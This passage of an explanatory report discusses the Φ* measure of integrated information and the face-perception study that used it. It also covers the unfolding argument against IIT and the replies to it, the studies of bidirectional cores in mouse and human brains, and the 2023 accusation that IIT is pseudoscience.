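Haun, Oizumi and colleagues had to make all of these choices in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (2017), which tested whether Φ* reflects what people see. Electrocorticography records from electrodes placed directly on the brain's surface. The six participants were neurosurgical patients who already had such electrodes on the side of the temporal lobe, its underside or both.

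In the main task, patients viewed a faint face with one eye while bright patterns flashed in front of the other. The patterns sometimes suppress the face, so a person may see it on one trial and miss it on the next even though the images are identical. Patients rated the face's visibility from 1 to 4. In a second task, a face appeared for 13 milliseconds before a mask of visual noise, and the researchers counted it as seen if the patient correctly named both its position and its expression. A third task showed faces and other objects for half a second without a mask.

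The researchers analysed four neighbouring channels at a time. Four channels contain 11 subsets of two or more, and the 11 values of Φ* form a pattern that roughly stands in for IIT's conceptual structure. They calculated Φ* in 200-millisecond windows at lags of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 milliseconds. Four channels allow only 14 partitions, including those with three or four parts, so the researchers could try every one. For each of the 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode array, they kept the channels and lag at which Φ* rose most after an image appeared.

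In one patient, channels over the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces, produced similar patterns in all three tasks whenever the patient saw a face. Three of the four channels had a higher Φ* together than all four did, because the fourth was only weakly connected to the rest. Across the 22 combinations, patterns of Φ* distinguished what patients had seen significantly better than patterns of mutual information or entropy from the same channels. The advantage also held in the three patients with enough trials for a comparison of identical images. This is the best evidence here, because only the experience differed.

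Choosing channels by their Φ* could have biased the comparison towards Φ*, so Haun and colleagues chose them again by entropy and by mutual information. Φ* still did best, though accuracy was lower overall. At most cortical sites, accuracy was close to chance on every measure. The result also depends on the IIT 2.0 normalisation, which Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi called inappropriate for continuous signals a few months later, so some of the partitions may be wrong.

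The researchers themselves also note a less theoretical explanation for the result, which is that each step from entropy to mutual information to Φ* removes some noise and could therefore make the patterns easier to sort, whether or not they mirror an experience. They do not present the study as a direct test of IIT, because each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons and they did not look for the complex to which the four channels might belong. One of the journal's reviewers doubted that detecting a face was sufficient evidence of consciousness.

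### Why the measures disagree

The study compared Φ* only with mutual information and entropy, so it doesn't show whether another measure of integration would have done as well. We can't assume so, because the measures can disagree. When the noise correlation in the two-unit example rises from 0 to 0.4, Φ_H goes up, Φ* goes down and Φ_G stays the same. Mediano, Seth and Barrett ran six candidate measures on networks of eight units, and no two agreed in every analysis.

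In their 2025 work on integrated information decomposition, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues trace the disagreement between measures to the kinds of information each one adds up. Two units can hold information redundantly, so that either is enough to recover it, or synergistically, so that recovering it takes both. One unit can also hold information alone. That makes four possibilities in the past (redundant, only in the first unit, only in the second, synergistic) and the same four in the present, for 16 combinations. These include information that moves from the first unit to the second and information that stays synergistic.

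Of the 16 terms, Φ_I, the information in the whole minus the information in its parts, adds nine and subtracts one, the information that both units held before and both still hold. Subtracting that term makes Φ_I negative for two units that always do the same thing. A revised version, Φ_R, adds the term back. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* uses Φ_R and estimates the added term as the smallest mutual information between either unit's past and either unit's present. For the two-unit example, Φ_R falls from 0.30 to 0.18 nats as the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.4, and it reaches zero when the units become identical.

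Φ_R therefore moves in the same direction as Φ* here, but it is about twice as large with uncorrelated noise and more than three times as large at a correlation of 0.4. Like Φ*, it can be positive for a system in which information flows only one way. On this account, each measure mixes several effects differently, so averaging the measures or picking the most sensitive one would not give a better estimate of Φ. Barrett and Mediano accept that any of them might track consciousness in suitable brain data, but they advise against treating them as approximations of whatever fundamental Φ the theory may eventually define.

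## Do the practical measures make the theory testable?

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that a practical measure could not provide evidence for IIT, even if it rose and fell with consciousness in every person tested. Their reason is that IIT ties consciousness to a system's wiring, whereas experiments on consciousness depend on what the system does. Supporters of IIT, by contrast, would take such a correlation as evidence for the theory.

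### The unfolding argument

The argument starts from a mathematical fact that the 2014 paper on IIT 3.0 had already used. Networks with loops can approximate any input–output function as closely as one likes, and so can feedforward networks if they have enough units. One can therefore "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward one that behaves the same way. Doerig and colleagues reason from four premises:

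1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in research on consciousness rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

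If proponents of IIT accept that the feedforward twin of a conscious system is conscious, IIT is false, because it assigns every feedforward system a Φ of zero. If they maintain that the twin is unconscious, no experiment could support that claim, and the theory is outside science. Doerig and colleagues argue that stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses does not solve this problem, because the stimulation is one more input.

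In a thought experiment from critics of IIT, a surgeon replaces a patient's auditory areas with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming nerve signals with the same outgoing signals as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before and the patient still talks about enjoying the sound of rain. If IIT holds that the patient's hearing is no longer conscious, nothing the patient says or does could confirm it.

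The construction also works in the other direction, raising Φ as high as one likes without changing the output. One can insert a component with a very high Φ into a feedforward network, then add a stage that undoes the component's effect on the signal. With a suitable component, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend theories of this kind. Tsuchiya and Haun had worked with Oizumi on the study of patients who looked at faces. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they accuse the critics of assuming behaviourism and functionalism from the start. They amend the premises by adding, in effect, "except for consciousness", so that two systems with the same inputs and outputs would be alike in every testable respect except, possibly,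 whether they are conscious. They also think it fair to use what is known about the inside of a human head when comparing a person with a black box that behaves identically.

This seems to be the strongest reply. The feedforward twin refutes IIT only if its reports prove that it is conscious, which is the point in dispute. Even if such a twin is possible, evidence about real brains, which have loops, could still count against IIT. If Φ turned out to be higher in dreamless sleep than in waking life, that would be strong evidence against IIT, whatever one believed about feedforward systems. Tononi and Boly want to validate the theory in people, who can report their experiences, and then use it to infer what happens in other systems.

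The ban on using brain activity may also exclude too much. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, because a feedforward network can broadcast too. But a giant lookup table with the right answer to every input would behave the same way without broadcasting anything, so someone who could observe only inputs and outputs could not tell the two apart. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) accordingly treats this as a problem for theories of consciousness in general. *When philosophical nuance matters* adds that IIT, too, allows different materials to support the same conscious structure. On this reading, IIT and its critics both care about functions, but the critics describe them in less detail.

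Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that science needs measurements, and that scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They also argue that IIT undermines itself. It bases its axioms on what people find in their own experience, but if consciousness can vary while every report stays the same, then consciousness has no effect on reports and nobody should trust them.

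This is a problem for IIT, though a smaller one than the critics suggest. Human descriptions of experience don't become unreliable just because some possible system would describe experiences it lacks. IIT's proponents also hold that consciousness has causal effects, and Tononi and Boly even say that people, not their neurons, cause their actions. But the critics are right that no report could confirm IIT's conclusion about a feedforward twin. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has to do so because the theory has succeeded elsewhere.

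Doerig and colleagues accept that measures of integration may be good markers of consciousness in humans. A recurrent network usually needs far fewer neurons than its feedforward equivalent, and space in the skull is limited. Waking brains might therefore have a high Φ because they process information efficiently, and consciousness might merely accompany this. If the unfolding argument is right, Φ* could still work as a consciousness meter, but its success would not explain consciousness.

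### What Φ* gives for a one-way connection

Φ* and Φ_G can both be positive without any feedback, so it is worth asking whether the argument affects them at all. The following calculation is this report's own. Take the earlier one-way pair, but let unit 1's previous value reach unit 2 at full strength instead of half. Unit 1's values and unit 2's noise each have a variance of 1. Unit 2's variance is therefore 2, and falls to 1 once one knows unit 1's past:

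I = ½ log (2/1) = 0.35 nats

As before, neither unit's present state carries information about its own past. The factorised decoder therefore assigns the same probability to a given present state whatever the past was, and the two terms in the formula for I*(β) cancel for every β:

I* = 0, so Φ* = 0.35 nats

IIT 3.0 gives zero, however one divides the signals into the discrete states it requires.

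If Φ* is the measure, a system being feedforward therefore does not imply that it is unconscious. This does little to help IIT, which requires that implication. The more general form of the argument still applies, because systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in Φ*. Suppose that unit 1 also drives a third unit, which has its own equally strong noise and affects nothing else. The output read from unit 2 does not change, but Φ* for the whole system rises to 0.55 nats if each unit counts as a separate part, and falls to 0.20 nats at the weakest cut.

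*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can pass from one overall state to the next in the same way and still have different values of Φ in IIT. The same can happen with Φ*, because I depends only on how the whole system's states follow one another, while I* also depends on which unit carries which part of the state.

### Two-way connections in the mouse brain

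Oizumi later restored the requirement dropped from Φ*, but in a different kind of measure. In *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) analysed a map of the connections in a mouse brain rather than recordings of its activity. They scored each cut by adding up the weights of the connections in each direction and keeping the smaller total, much as IIT 3.0 keeps the lower of a subset's values for causes and effects. A cut with a total of 4 in one direction and 0 in the other scores 0. If the totals are 3 and 1, it scores 1, and if they are 2 and 2, it scores 2. A measure that averaged the two directions would give 2 in all three cases.

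The map covers 426 regions, half in each hemisphere. The researchers searched for complexes with the 2020 method, which is exact for this measure. The three strongest complexes consisted almost entirely of regions of the isocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The only other regions in them were the basolateral amygdala, which is important for emotion, and the claustrum, which Francis Crick had suspected of coordinating conscious experience. Thalamic regions joined complexes of slightly lower strength. The cerebellum and brainstem scored low.

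When the researchers ignored the direction of connections, the pattern disappeared. Regions from nearly every major division of the brain appeared in the strong complexes, and two regions with a strong connection one way and a weak one back scored highest. Counting connections did not reproduce the original pattern either, since many regions in the original strong complexes had few connections.

The result fits the usual view of which regions matter for consciousness, including that the cerebellum contributes little. But Kitazono and colleagues judged this fit against earlier literature, and they acknowledge that nobody has established a role for the basolateral amygdala. They also note that many major theories expect two-way connections to matter, so the finding does little to favour IIT over its rivals. Their measure is zero for a feedforward replacement, as IIT requires. The unfolding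 argument would therefore fully apply if anyone equated the measure with consciousness, but the researchers use it only to locate likely regions.

Anatomy also cannot show when an animal is conscious. In the University of Tokyo's *Pinpointing consciousness in animal brain using mouse "brain map"* (2022), Oizumi explains that the brain's connections are static while consciousness changes from moment to moment, so researchers need to study activity directly. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, studied activity in brain scans of 352 people at rest and during seven tasks. They used transfer entropy to estimate the influence of each of 232 regions on every other, then searched the resulting network for two-way cores.

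The strongest cores were again mostly cortical, and they tended to include places where electrical stimulation had changed what patients perceived in an earlier study. This is a better check than agreement with the literature, because stimulation intervenes in the brain. However, the sample was small and the association was not statistically robust. The central cores were also related to basic sensory and motor functions, so their connection with consciousness remains uncertain.

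### The charge of pseudoscience

Work of this kind became part of a public quarrel in 2023. In June, the philosopher David Chalmers won a 25-year-old bet with the neuroscientist Christof Koch that nobody would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by then. The bet was settled when results came out from a joint test of IIT and global workspace theory, and the event brought IIT a great deal of publicity. In an open letter published on 16 September, 124 scientists and philosophers called IIT pseudoscience (Medical Xpress, 2023).

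The letter objected to the publicity, and Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reports a further fear behind it, that clinical and ethical decisions would suffer if people took IIT seriously. The letter's main scientific complaint was that the theory's core claims are untestable. Others replied that the charge was itself harmful. According to an article in The Conversation, both sides worried about the reputation of the whole field, the critics because of IIT and their opponents because of the accusation.

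In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik, who co-led the joint test, says the researchers tested IIT and even falsified one of its predictions. The article also cites a 2022 review that counted 101 empirical studies involving the theory. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, argues there that one could make the same complaint about other theories of consciousness.

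Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) expanded the critics' case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in April 2025. They object that calculating Φ would require analyzing every component of a brain at every scale of space and time, which they consider impossible even in principle. They also object to IIT's claim that a grid of inactive logic gates can be conscious, writing that if that consciousness has no observable consequences, one might as well say that the grid has a soul.

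Klincewicz and colleagues consider research merely inspired by IIT scientific and potentially useful, but they deny that it tests the theory. Such research has found, for example, that brain activity is more complex in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Almost any sensible measure of complexity would show the same difference, and rival theories predict it too. Waking people also differ from people in a coma in many ways besides consciousness. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that IIT needs a measure that follows directly from its mathematics, as the velocity of a pendulum follows from the equation for its motion.

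Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 that includes Oizumi, replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*. They argue that IIT starts from consciousness, which is subjective, and accounts for it in objective and testable terms. They cite decades of conceptual, mathematical and experimental work, and see the accusation as a sign of crisis in computational functionalism, the dominant approach, which holds that consciousness depends on the functions or computations a system performs. Tononi and Boly add that IIT can explain why consciousness returns in dreams, and that it has led to practical ways of assessing patients who cannot respond.

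In the sources discussed here, Oizumi makes no separate statement about the accusation or about consciousness in machines. Oizumi's signature shows support for the reply as a whole, but not necessarily for every line. It also doesn't show agreement with Tononi and Boly's claim that today's computers might come to do everything people do without experiencing anything. In the 2022 press release, Oizumi describes the laboratory's ultimate goal as finding "the mathematical relationship between consciousness and the brain", which someone could pursue without accepting that consciousness is identical to Φ.

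Gomez-Marin and Seth take a middle position in the same journal. They critically examine the pseudoscience charge and ask what the field could learn from the clash. Seth also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues, which takes a similar position, crediting IIT with real achievements and faulting its mathematics.

The critics seem too harsh on IIT for its imprecise predictions. They accept rival theories as scientific while conceding that those theories' predictions are often not quantitatively precise, so imprecision alone cannot disqualify IIT. But they seem right that a successful experiment supports IIT's core only if its prediction depends on that core, and that the predicted contrast between waking and sleep does not depend on it.

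### Is Φ* the measure the critics ask for?

Φ* comes closer to what the critics want than most measures do, because it has a mathematical link to one version of the theory. It equals the Φ of IIT 2.0 when all past states are equally likely. The best-known alternative is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. PCI reliably falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients. IIT inspired PCI, but nobody can derive it from Φ for a realistic model of the brain.

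The link between the practical measures and IIT does not extend to the current theory. Past states are not all equally likely in recorded data, and IIT has since changed its definition of Φ twice. Barrett and colleagues hold that the current Φ has no defined value for a brain, so they conclude that all the measures applied to brain data so far are proxies for Φ rather than approximations of it.

In their sense, one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and we can say how far apart they could be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path, because physicists can use Einstein's theory to bound the error. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two. One quantity can be both an approximation and a proxy. An estimate of transfer entropy from two EEG channels approximates the value that unlimited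 data would give, but it is only a proxy for the flow of information between the areas of cortex underneath.

The one-way pair shows how far Φ* can be from the later versions of Φ. If unit 1's signal reaches unit 2 with strength g, then

Φ* = ½ log (1 + g²)

This is 0.35 nats for g = 1 and 2.31 nats for g = 10, and it grows without limit as g increases, while the IIT 3.0 value stays at zero. For IIT 2.0 and a system of n on/off units, the error is at least bounded, because both quantities lie between 0 and n bits. But the error could still be as large as that whole range, so the bound is no use in an experiment.

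The lack of a useful bound weakens any test of IIT. If Φ* failed to distinguish waking from dreamless sleep, a supporter of IIT could blame the proxy. When Φ* succeeds, as it did in distinguishing what patients had seen in the face study, a critic can attribute the result to a simpler property that Φ* shares with other measures. Barrett and colleagues estimate that existing proxies reflect at most two of the theory's six axioms, so either response is hard to rule out. Φ* is therefore not yet the measure that Klincewicz and colleagues ask for, although its origin in IIT 2.0 makes it more than a generic measure of complexity.

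### Strong and weak versions of the theory

How much this matters depends on which version of IIT one wants to test. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, which identifies consciousness everywhere with the quantities the theory defines, from weak IIT, which looks for measures that help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. The PCI results support weak IIT without requiring the belief that logic gates are conscious. Klincewicz and colleagues criticize the strong version but allow that a weaker one, without the axioms, might fit into ordinary cognitive neuroscience.

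In 2023, Leung and Tsuchiya divided weak IIT into "inspired" and "aspirational" work. Inspired work borrows general ideas from IIT, such as the importance of integration, without using its mathematics. Aspirational work keeps as much of the mathematics as the data allow, with the aim of eventually testing the theory itself. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) mention the "aspirational" label when discussing attempts to match the structure of experiences, as revealed by people's comparisons, to structures of information in the brain. Their chapter is for a book that Tsuchiya and Oizumi are editing.

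Under this division, Φ* is aspirational, especially in the face study, which used patterns of Φ* in place of IIT's conceptual structure. Φ_G is also aspirational, although Oizumi and colleagues derived it by extending transfer entropy and proposed it only as a potential measure of levels of consciousness. The mouse study is closer to inspired work, because it uses IIT's ideas of a weakest cut and a complex but sums connection weights instead of calculating information.
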